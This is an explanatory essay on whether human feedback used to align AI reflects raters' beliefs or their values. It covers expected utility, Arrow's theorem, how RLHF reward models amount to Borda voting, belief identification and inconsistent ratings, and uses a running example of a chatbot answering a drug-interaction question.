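# Aggregating beliefs versus aggregating preferences when aligning AI to groups

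## What is the difference between what a group believes and what it prefers?

An AI system that serves many people has to act on conflicting views. For example, a developer must decide in advance whether its chatbot should answer when someone asks if two medicines are safe to take together, and users will disagree. Some want it to refuse because they think its answers are unreliable. Others think its answers are fairly reliable but want it to refuse because they care a great deal about the remaining risk. The first reason is a belief about the world, while the second is a matter of values.

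Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' opinions into one decision, has different methods for combining beliefs and combining preferences. Anyone applying these methods to people's opinions about an AI therefore has to know whether those opinions express beliefs or preferences.

### Belief, value and preference

A *belief* is how likely a person thinks a factual claim is, given as a probability between 0 and 1 or, more coarsely, as a yes or no. A *value*, or utility, is how good or bad she holds an outcome to be, supposing that it happens. A *preference* is her ranking of the options in front of her, and it results from her beliefs and values together. The usual account of how they combine is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how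 to choose means to one's ends. The expected utility of an action *a* is

$$\mathrm{EU}(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(s,a)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *p(s)* is the probability the person gives to that state, and *u(s,a)* is the utility, for her, of the outcome of action *a* in that state. For each action, she multiplies probability by utility in every state and adds up the results, and she prefers the action with the highest total. The encyclopedia's example is a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. The choice depends on a belief about how likely the egg is to be rotten and a value judgment about how much worse a ruined omelette is than a small one.

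In the medical question, suppose that answering is worth 10 if the answer is safe to act on and −10 if it is not, and that refusing is worth 0 either way. Ana and Ben both accept these values, but Ana puts the chance that the answer is safe at 0.7 and Ben puts it at 0.2. For Ana, answering has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, so she wants the AI to answer. For Ben, it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so he wants the AI to refuse. They want the same outcomes and disagree about what the AI should do only because they disagree about how likely the answer is to be safe.

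In a second case, Ana disagrees with Carla. They share the estimate of 0.7 and agree that a safe answer is worth 10, but Carla puts the harm of an unsafe one at 30. Her sum is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so she too wants a refusal.

| | Chance the answer is safe | Good if safe | Harm if unsafe | Expected utility of answering | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | +4 | answer |
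| Ben | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | −6 | refuse |
| Carla | 0.7 | 10 | 30 | −2 | refuse |

Anyone who collected only the last column would put Ben and Carla in the same camp. They part company as soon as new evidence arrives. With good *g* and harm *h*, answering beats refusing whenever the chance of safety exceeds *h*/(*g* + *h*). That threshold is 0.5 for Ana and Ben and 0.75 for Carla. So a person's values fix how safe the answer has to be, and her beliefs determine whether she thinks it is that safe. If a careful trial showed the chance to be 0.6, and all three accepted the result, Ben would come over to Ana's side and Carla would stay where she was, although they would now agree on every relevant fact. At 0.9 all three would want the AI to answer. (A fourth person, who thinks that software has no business giving medical advice even when the advice is good, would not budge at any probability.)

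According to the encyclopedia, typical individuals depart from expected utility theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the ways: people respond to how a choice is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Some values may also not fit on a single scale. These are serious objections to calculating expected utility, but they weaken the distinction between beliefs and preferences much less. A person who could never say whether the harm is worth 10 or 30 may still be mistaken about whether two drugs interact, and may care more than her neighbour does about what happens if they do.

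### Why the difference matters for combining views

Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.2 cannot both be good estimates. Someone could follow up a thousand comparable answers and count how many proved safe. If about 700 did, Ana was close and Ben was far off. Because a belief can be right or wrong by a standard outside the group, the group can judge its method of combining beliefs by how often the method gets things right. It also has a reason to listen more to members with a good record. No such count could settle the disagreement between Ana and Carla, because they differ in what they prefer.

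Philosophers have long disputed whether anything else could settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry on mathematical results about when groups reach correct decisions, distinguishes the kinds of fact that can make a decision correct. When logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, only logical facts matter. When a panel predicts the average global temperature in 2100, empirical facts matter too. When a parliament votes on money for the health system, the correct decision also depends on normative facts, which are facts about what is valuable or what people ought to do. Critics doubt that normative facts exist. Judgments of taste may simply express desires. For moral judgments, both the existence and the nature of such facts are controversial.

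Someone can think that values have a standard without believing in eternal moral truths. On a constructivist view, a society makes its own moral facts, and these could serve as the standard for a vote if the society made them before the vote. It is therefore too quick to conclude that only beliefs have a standard. It is safer to say that treating a value as an error requires more argument than treating a belief as one. Anyone who averages away Carla's weighting of harm as an error takes a side in a live philosophical dispute, while anyone who treats Ben's 0.2 as an error assumes only that the drugs either interact or don't.

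Beliefs and preferences also differ in scale. Probabilities all run from 0 to 1, so averaging Ana's and Ben's at least makes sense. Utilities have no common zero or unit. A person's choices don't determine which zero or unit to use for her utilities, just as the weather doesn't determine whether a temperature is given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the example, the three people share a scale by assumption. With real people, adding one person's +4 to another's −6 is meaningless until someone justifies treating their units as equal.

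The economist Kenneth Arrow worked with rankings alone because he doubted that anyone could compare the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose the AI can answer in full (A), give a general warning and suggest a pharmacist (B), or refuse (C), and that three people rank these options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle with no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century, and Arrow proved in 1951 that it extends beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form of his result, which is that no method of turning individual rankings of more than two options into a group ranking can meet all of five conditions. The method must accept any combination of rankings; it must always produce a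 ranking without cycles; it must place one option above another whenever everyone does; it must not let one person's strict preferences always prevail; and it must rank any two options based only on how the members rank those two. Each condition looks mild on its own, but every voting rule in use breaks at least one. The theorem applies whether a person's ranking rests on a mistake about pharmacology or on a settled concern for patients, because the method takes only the rankings as input.

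### How people's views enter the training of an AI

Most people's views reach a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure. Annotators read a prompt and two possible responses and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a *reward model*, a function *r* that gives every response a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. In the commonest version the predicted probability that an annotator picks *y* over *y′* is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that about 88% will choose the leader. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses,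 with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. When annotators disagree, the usual practice is to treat their choices as noisy readings of one true score. If Ana picks the answer while Ben and Carla pick the refusal, a reward model free to fit those three choices exactly gives the refusal a lead of about 0.69, for whatever reasons they chose. (Fitting the scores also amounts to applying a particular voting rule, which the developers may never have discussed.)

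Constitutional training starts from written principles instead. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, introduced a version in 2022, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The model drafted a response and revised it to fit a principle drawn from the list. After several rounds, the final version became a training example. A separate model then read pairs of responses alongside some of the principles, and its probability of choosing each response replaced a human annotator's choice in fitting the reward model. Anthropic still trains its models on such a document. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, state that it plays a crucial role in training, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that its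 uses include generating synthetic data and ranking responses. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), research on the method typically takes the constitution as given, which in practice may mean that a company's board has decided on it. Even if the public helped to write the constitution, the model would still need factual beliefs to apply it. For example, a principle against dangerous medical advice expresses a value, but the model has to judge whether a particular answer is dangerous.

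### How the question entered alignment research

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, had been merging the choices of many annotators for years before they paid much attention to social choice theory. Conitzer and colleagues called for that to change in a paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They asked which people should judge an AI's outputs, by what criteria, and how developers should combine the judgments. They also asked how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences.

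Conitzer and colleagues expected a more principled approach to improve fairness and accuracy, two benefits that bear on the distinction between beliefs and preferences. The system would be fairer because it would take account of more people. They also suggest that input from a diverse group should give better feedback about what is true, citing work on "epistemic democracy", the use of votes to settle questions of fact. Fairness matters when people's preferences compete, whereas accuracy is a sensible goal only when there is a fact to get right. They also list probabilities and yes/no judgments, alongside preferences, among the things that groups can combine, and they warn that each can go wrong in its own way. Group preferences can form a cycle, as described above, and group judgments can contradict one another, as when a court's majority views on the reasons do not fit its majority verdict.

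The paper discusses both voting on facts and aggregating preferences, but it does not offer a way to tell which of the two a given piece of feedback calls for. In its first detailed proposal, a jury of evaluators ranks the possible responses, an explicit voting rule merges the rankings, and the developers train the reward model on the result. This would usefully open the choice of rule to inspection, but Ben and Carla would still submit identical rankings. The paper comes closest to the problem when it discusses anonymity, the requirement that the result should not change if two voters swap ballots. The paper suggests that developers might sometimes drop this requirement because some evaluators have more experience than others. Experience in pharmacology is a good reason to trust an evaluator's estimate that the answer is safe, but a much weaker reason to let her decide how much harm a patient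 should risk. Giving her whole ranking a single weight increases her influence over both judgments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the field's reliance on preferences on different grounds. They call approaches that treat preferences as basic "preferentist", and argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They also argue that applied methods confuse a judgment about one norm, such as whether a response is harmless, with a preference that takes everything into account. To measure how common the reliance on preferences is, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation.

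Those percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cited four well-known ones, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so the sample probably leaned towards preference-based methods. Annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, and about 85% of the time on whether it relied on preferences or principles. Even allowing generously for this, treating preferences and values as the same thing seems to be normal practice. It is harder to say how often researchers separate either of them from belief, because none of the thirteen questions that Smart and colleagues asked about each paper was about what the annotators took to be true.

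## Do people's ratings of AI answers show what they want or what they believe?

When a rater marks a refusal as better than an answer, her rating combines her beliefs with her values. To separate the two, a developer needs either a training method that preserves the difference or further information from the rater. The standard method does not preserve it, and observing more of her choices of the same kind often does not help.

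### What reward learning computes

Halpern and colleagues examine the standard method under ideal conditions, where the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each response to each other response, and the reward model can give every response whatever score fits best. Under these conditions, the usual model of choices, the Bradley-Terry model, ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda rule.

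The Borda score of a response *y* is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen rival:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\right]$$

Here *D* is the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison, and *P(y ≻ z)* is the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*. By the theorem, any finite scores *r\** that best fit the choices rank the responses *D* can produce in the same order as their Borda scores.

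The proof is short. Training looks for the scores that minimise the loss

$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\right]$$

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's score is zero. Working out that derivative gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\right]=\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

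So the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Now let *f(t)* be the predicted average win rate of a response with score *t*. Raising *t* raises the predicted chance of beating every rival, so *f* always increases. Since Borda(*y*) = *f*(*r\**(*y*)) for every response, sorting by score and sorting by Borda score give the same order. (Ernst Zermelo already had the central equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.)

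To see how this rule treats beliefs, suppose that 100 raters compare a full answer to the medical question, a general warning and a refusal. They all share Ana's values (10 for a safe answer, −10 for an unsafe one, 0 for a refusal) and value a warning at 3 if the full answer would have been safe and 0 otherwise. Fifty-five raters share Ana's estimate that the answer is safe with probability 0.7, so they rank the answer first (expected value +4), then the warning (+2.1), then the refusal (0). The other forty-five share Ben's estimate of 0.2, so they rank the warning first (+0.6), then the refusal (0), then the answer (−6).

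The full answer beats each rival among 55% of raters, so its Borda score is 0.55. The warning beats the full answer among 45% and the refusal among everyone, so its score is the average, 0.725. The reward model puts the warning on top, although a majority prefer the full answer. The Borda rule typically favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that divide people. Many developers first replace each split among raters with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the method into a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. The full answer would come first under that rule.

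The raters in the example all have the same values. If a trial convinced all 100 of them that the chance of safety was 0.6, they would prefer the full answer, which would score +2, to the warning, which would score +1.8. The reward model treats their disagreement about a fact as a difference in preferences, so it settles on a compromise between two estimates, one of which is badly wrong.

The survey by Halpern and colleagues also treats conflicting choices as conflicting preferences. It assumes each rater has a hidden reward function over responses and does not model beliefs and values separately. It does consider how strongly people feel, which comparisons also lose. A single comparison from each rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two camps with strong preferences, but two comparisons from each can, under some assumptions about how preferences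 are structured. Such data would show how strongly Ben prefers a refusal, but not that he prefers it because he distrusts the answer.

Real reward models fall short of the ideal case partly because they learn from sparse data. They also score every response with the same set of parameters, so a fitted model can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Scores can also change when the developer adds near-duplicates of an answer to the comparison. Even a model that fit the ratings perfectly would lose the raters' reasons for them.

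### Why more choices do not settle the matter

A developer may not be able to recover a rater's beliefs by collecting more of her choices. Economists have long known that this can be impossible even when they observe every choice a person would ever make. They call this the identification problem, and Tsakas (2025) explains it in *Belief identification by proxy*.

Take a person with beliefs *p* and utilities *u*, and pick any other probabilities *q* that are positive for the same states. Then multiply her utilities in each state by *p(s)/q(s)*. The expected utility of an action *a* under the new beliefs and the new utilities is

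$$\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,a)\right]=\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)$$

The *q(s)* cancels, so the new pair gives every action the same expected utility as the old one. Two people described by the two pairs would make identical choices, even between actions nobody has thought of yet.

Carla shares Ana's estimate but puts the harm of an unsafe answer at 30. She has a double of this kind, Dana, who thinks the answer is safe with probability 0.4375 and weighs good and harm equally.

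| | Chance the answer is safe | Answer, if safe | Answer, if unsafe | Warning, if safe | Warning, if unsafe | Expected utility of answer | Expected utility of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.7 | 10 | −30 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2.1 |
| Dana | 0.4375 | 16 | −16 | 4.8 | 0 | −2 | 2.1 |

Dana's utilities are Carla's multiplied by 0.7/0.4375 = 1.6 in the safe state and by 0.3/0.5625, or about 0.53, in the unsafe state. Both women rank the warning first, the refusal second and the answer last, with equally strong preferences. A developer who assumes that everyone weighs good and harm equally will attribute Dana's beliefs and utilities to Carla, and will conclude that Carla doubts the answer when she actually fears the consequences.

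The two descriptions predict the same choices only while the two women's beliefs don't change. If both learn that the chance of safety is 0.6, Dana wants the full answer and Carla still does not. Some theorists have argued that the difference doesn't matter because the predictions are the same, but it matters when an AI knows more pharmacology than its raters. Mistaking beliefs for preferences, or the reverse, then leads the AI to the wrong action.

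The traditional way to separate beliefs from wants is to offer people bets and assume that money is worth the same to them whatever turns out to be true. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives an example where this fails. A man is paralysed, and his wife privately puts his chance of recovery at 10%. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An economist who made the usual assumption would infer that she thinks paralysis is 10% likely and recovery 90% likely. She offers so little because an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband is well enough to enjoy it with her. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes the assumption as arbitrary and untestable, because scaling a person's utilities in one state has the same effect on her choices as changing her belief.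 Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, and said that he would live with it until something better came along.

All this assumes that people maximise expected utility without error. If they also reason badly, there are even more possible explanations for their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two parts: a reward function, which contains her goals, and a "planner", which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her false beliefs, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the goal.

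Scientists usually deal with such an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. Consider three explanations of why Ben refuses:

- He wants patients to be well, and he underrates the AI's answers.
- He wants refusals for their own sake, and he gets what he wants.
- He wants patients to come to harm, and he reliably chooses whatever serves his wishes worst.

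The third explanation flips two signs in the first, so a program that encodes it is about equally long. The second is probably shorter than either, because it needs no account of how Ben misjudges drugs. The result about flipped signs is proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones is supported by informal argument, mainly that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is impossible. People often infer one another's wishes correctly because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err. A developer has to supply such assumptions too, because the data do not contain them.

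Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who compares short clips of a robot moving on a grid. She wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot moves left, away from the treasure. She will prefer this clip if she believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. An AI that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes that she knows this too, will wrongly infer that she wants the robot at the left edge.

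Their remedy is to score a clip by the sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

where *r* is the reward for what happens during the clip and *V* is the person's own estimate of how things will go from the state where it ends. They prove that if some *r* and *V* together account for all her choices between clips, then *r* alone expresses her goals, even if *V* rests on false beliefs. The mistake about the grid ends up in *V*, where it does no damage. One can see why this works by comparing two clips that end in the same state. *V* is equal for both, so her choice between them depends on *r* only.

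The theorem requires that a fixed reward function express what a rater wants in the long run, and that her choices between clips match her preferences among the futures she imagines after them. The clips must also show the things she cares about, as a robot video can. But a rater who reads an answer about two medicines sees no patient, and nearly everything that matters to her happens after the text ends. We can then learn a lot from her comparisons of texts about what she expects to follow, but little about how she values it.

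### Beliefs about the AI's own ability

Raters also have beliefs about the system they are helping to train. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, included these beliefs in a model of how people choose. In their opening example, a self-driving car can take a short route along the edge of a cliff or a long one well away from it. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly, so a rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer a clip of the cliff road. A car trained on her preference will take that road, and if it drives less well than she assumed, it may go over the edge.

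In their belief-based preference model, the chance that a rater prefers clip *h* to clip *h′* is

$$P(h\succ h')=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[G(h)-G(h')]\big),\qquad G(h)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}A^{b}(s_t,a_t)$$

The term *A^b(s,a)*, called an advantage, measures how much better it is to take action *a* in state *s* than to do what the AI would ordinarily do there. The superscript *b* means that the rater works this out for the AI as she imagines it, whereas earlier models used the advantage for a perfect AI. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps, and α sets how closely her choices follow the scores.

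Dandekar and colleagues also bound the damage from a mistaken belief. Their benchmark is the belief that would lead, through the resulting ratings, to the best AI that training on those clips can produce. Suppose that a rater's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the benchmark by δ. Then the trained AI's expected total reward, *J*, satisfies

$$J_{\text{mistaken}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{best}}-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

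With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 causes a loss of at most 10. The bound divides by 1 − γ to cover the worst case, in which the AI keeps returning to the state where the rater was wrong. The proof assumes noiseless ratings of single steps and an AI that stores a separate choice for each state. A language model does not store its choices separately, so adjusting it for one situation changes its behaviour in others.

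A simulation on a small grid with cliffs varied both how often the AI slipped into a random move and how often the simulated rater thought it did. An AI that never slipped scored 7.92 on average when the rater knew this, and between 1.71 and 3.49 when she thought it did slip. A correct belief also gave the best result at the two highest rates of slipping. The exception was an AI that slipped 10% of the time, which did better when the rater believed it never slipped (3.11) than when she knew the true rate (1.47).

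They then tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their ratings. After attention checks and balancing, 138 of the 259 participants remained in the analysis, 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash leaned further towards caution than people who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Setting ties aside, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen good driving about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

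The study shows that a short video can change ratings, but it is weaker evidence that the video did so by changing beliefs. To check whether beliefs had changed, the researchers asked participants who had watched a video to say which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 scored the written replies for how safe they made the car sound. Scores were lower after the crash video. But watching a crash can also make crashes more vivid, so that people weigh them more heavily without thinking any worse of the car. Either a lower estimate of the car's skill or a greater dislike of crashes would push ratings towards caution, which is the identification problem again.

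### When a rating reflects neither a settled belief nor a settled value

So far we have assumed that each rater has definite beliefs and values, even if they are hard to recover. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is always true. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which has found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

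Researchers searched two public datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they picked out three pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of it.

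Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that 25 involved no real attitude and 14 involved a preference made up on the spot. These proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers chose cases where the scores differed by 15 points or more. Their classification of the reactor ratings as a preference made up in response to surface wording is also open to dispute. The two requests use different technical language, so the rater may not have recognised the second as sabotage. In that case, she was mistaken about a fact, and her view of sabotage had not changed.

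A developer might respond by dropping inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, this would reverse the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests, because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The new verdicts would not obviously be better. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severe raters. It could remove people with more permissive values along with people who have no view.

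Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Two raters who prefer different dates may agree on the historical facts and want the same thing from a chatbot, but disagree about which event the question refers to. A reward model that must rank one date above the other will score the second as a worse answer.

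Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, to see how often several answers are acceptable. Three people judged the same three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards responses with majority support.

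That is true, but the 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared readings of a question than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The explanations that participants wrote for each judgment are stronger evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three judges accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and gave coherent reasons for doing so. A forced choice between the two responses would have recorded a conflict even though these judges thought both answers were good.

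### What else a developer could ask

Choices alone do not separate beliefs from values, so a developer has to ask raters for more information. The most direct method is to ask them for a probability and pay them by a scoring rule, a formula that rewards accurate forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who reports probability *r* that the answer is safe receives 100 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) if it is safe and 100 × (1 − *r*²) if it is not. If Ana believes the probability is 0.7 and reports that, she receives 91 or 51, for an expected payment of 79. If she reports 0.9 instead, she receives 99 or 19, for an expected payment of 75. Her expected payment is highest when she reports what she believes.

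This works if money is worth the same to her either way. If it is worth γ₁ when the answer is safe and γ₂ when it is not, her best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_2}$$

Tsakas applies this to the wife, with her husband's recovery in place of the safe answer. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 9 by 81 gives 9 to 1, so she reports 90% while believing 10%. Most paid raters have no such stake in whether two medicines interact, so the rule should work tolerably well for them. It will work less well for political questions, or for people whose jobs depend on the answer. It also needs a fact that somebody will eventually check, because the payment depends on how accurate the report was.

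For people who do have a stake, Tsakas suggests asking about something else. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which he took. A scoring rule can therefore get her to report honestly how likely he is to have taken the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. Say she answers 0.25 and 0.5625. Her overall probability for the placebo is 0.5, so her probability *R* that he recovers during the trial must satisfy 0.25*R* + 0.5625(1 − *R*) = 0.5, which gives *R* = 0.2. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1. Since a placebo changes nothing, this is also her probability that he would recover without the trial, the 10% that could not be read from her bets.

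Tsakas shows that the method can use a doctor's prediction instead of a real drug trial, if the wife knows that the doctor is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. A developer could adapt this by telling a rater that a reviewer had approved the medical answer, and that the reviewer was either a pharmacist or somebody guessing. The rater would have to answer a set of conditional questions, which many people would find hard. The calculation also depends on raters updating their beliefs correctly, or on the developer being able to correct for their errors.

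*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes a shorter test that developers could use if they only want to know whether someone is exaggerating. After a Democrat forecasts her candidate's chances, the researcher offers her a choice between two coin tosses. The first results in either both a prize for her and a donation to the campaign, or neither. The second results in exactly one of the two. If she values the prize more if her candidate wins, she will choose the first toss, and the researcher can infer that her forecast was too high.

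Developers should also keep each person's answers together. In *Belief Identification in Populations*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle (2026) find that anonymous probabilities collected one question at a time may not reveal the beliefs held in a population. Suppose two medicines may interact strongly, mildly or not at all. Three people assign these possibilities the probabilities (1/6, 2/6, 3/6), (2/6, 3/6, 1/6) and (3/6, 1/6, 2/6). Three others assign (1/6, 3/6, 2/6), (3/6, 2/6, 1/6) and (2/6, 1/6, 3/6). The two groups give the same set of probabilities for every yes-or-no question about the interaction, even though no one in the first group has the same beliefs as anyone in the second.

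Probabilities show what raters believe, but not which belief lay behind a rating or what a rater would want if she changed her mind. To learn that, a developer can ask people to suppose that the facts are different. Economists have proposed versions of this method since the 1970s, and psychologists have run related experiments, which the next section discusses. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) gives the idea a formal basis. It shows that if the preferences a person has when supposing each possible event satisfy a consistency condition, a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for each state can represent them all.

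If the developer asks what raters would want if the answer were certainly safe, or certainly unsafe, Ana, Ben and Carla all give the same replies. Asking this can identify a person who thinks that software should never give medical advice, but it doesn't reveal the trade-off on which Ana and Carla differ. To learn about that trade-off, the developer has to stipulate a probability, as the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983.

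| Question | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the AI answer or refuse? | answer | refuse | refuse |
| How likely is the answer to be safe? | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| What if it were certainly safe? | answer | answer | answer |
| What if 6 in 10 such answers were safe? | answer | answer | refuse |

The last question distinguishes Ben from Carla without asking anyone to report a belief. It would also distinguish Carla from Dana, who makes the same unprompted choices but would want the AI to answer. However, the reply has no consequences. The rater may also be unable to imagine the stipulated facts, or may rely on her own beliefs without saying so. Someone convinced that chatbots are unreliable may read "6 in 10" and still consider the answer dangerous.

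Asking for reasons is the only one of these methods that can reveal a problem the developer has not anticipated. If a rater writes that Malaysia was formed in 1963, the developer learns that the question had two readings, which asking for a probability or a supposition would not have shown. If Ben writes that these answers are often wrong, someone can test that claim. But reasons need interpretation, and they often mix facts with values. Chua and colleagues report that judges accepted the second response about Gaza because it balanced principle against career and offered realistic options. The first reason is a value judgment and the second is a factual one. People who make up a preference on the spot can make up a reason for it just as quickly, so a fluent explanation does not prove that they hold a settled view. Repeating the question some days later is a better test, and it requires one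 more rating.

Asking for reasons is therefore most useful early on, with a small sample of raters, to find out which facts and readings of the question they disagree on. The developer can then ask the other raters precise questions about probabilities and suppositions. This takes each rater longer than picking the better of two answers, so it makes most sense for prompts where raters are split and a mistake would be serious.

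## How much of what looks like a conflict of values is disagreement about facts?

Asking raters for probabilities and suppositions is useful only if much of their disagreement is about facts. Better evidence would end most of the conflict over medical questions if most people who want a refusal are like Ben, who doubts the answers, but very little of it if they are like Carla, who dreads the harm. Psychologists and economists have asked the same question about morality and politics, mostly in the United States, and reached very different answers.

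Counting the kinds of claims people make does not answer this question. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had an AI model sort 2,262 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. It labelled 45% of the posts as value claims, 28% as factual claims and 27% as policy claims. The sample includes only posts whose author changed their mind after a reply, so the shares may not hold elsewhere. A policy claim such as "chatbots should not give medical advice" can also rest on either Ben's reason or Carla's. Researchers have therefore measured beliefs and values separately, or tried to change one to see whether the verdict changes.

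### Who is vulnerable to harm?

*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent argument that much of what looks like a conflict of values is disagreement about facts. It argues that people across the political spectrum condemn whatever they think harms a victim, but disagree about who is especially vulnerable to harm. The main rival account, Moral Foundations Theory, holds that liberals care mostly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity. Across twelve studies, Womick and colleagues found that assumptions about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did.

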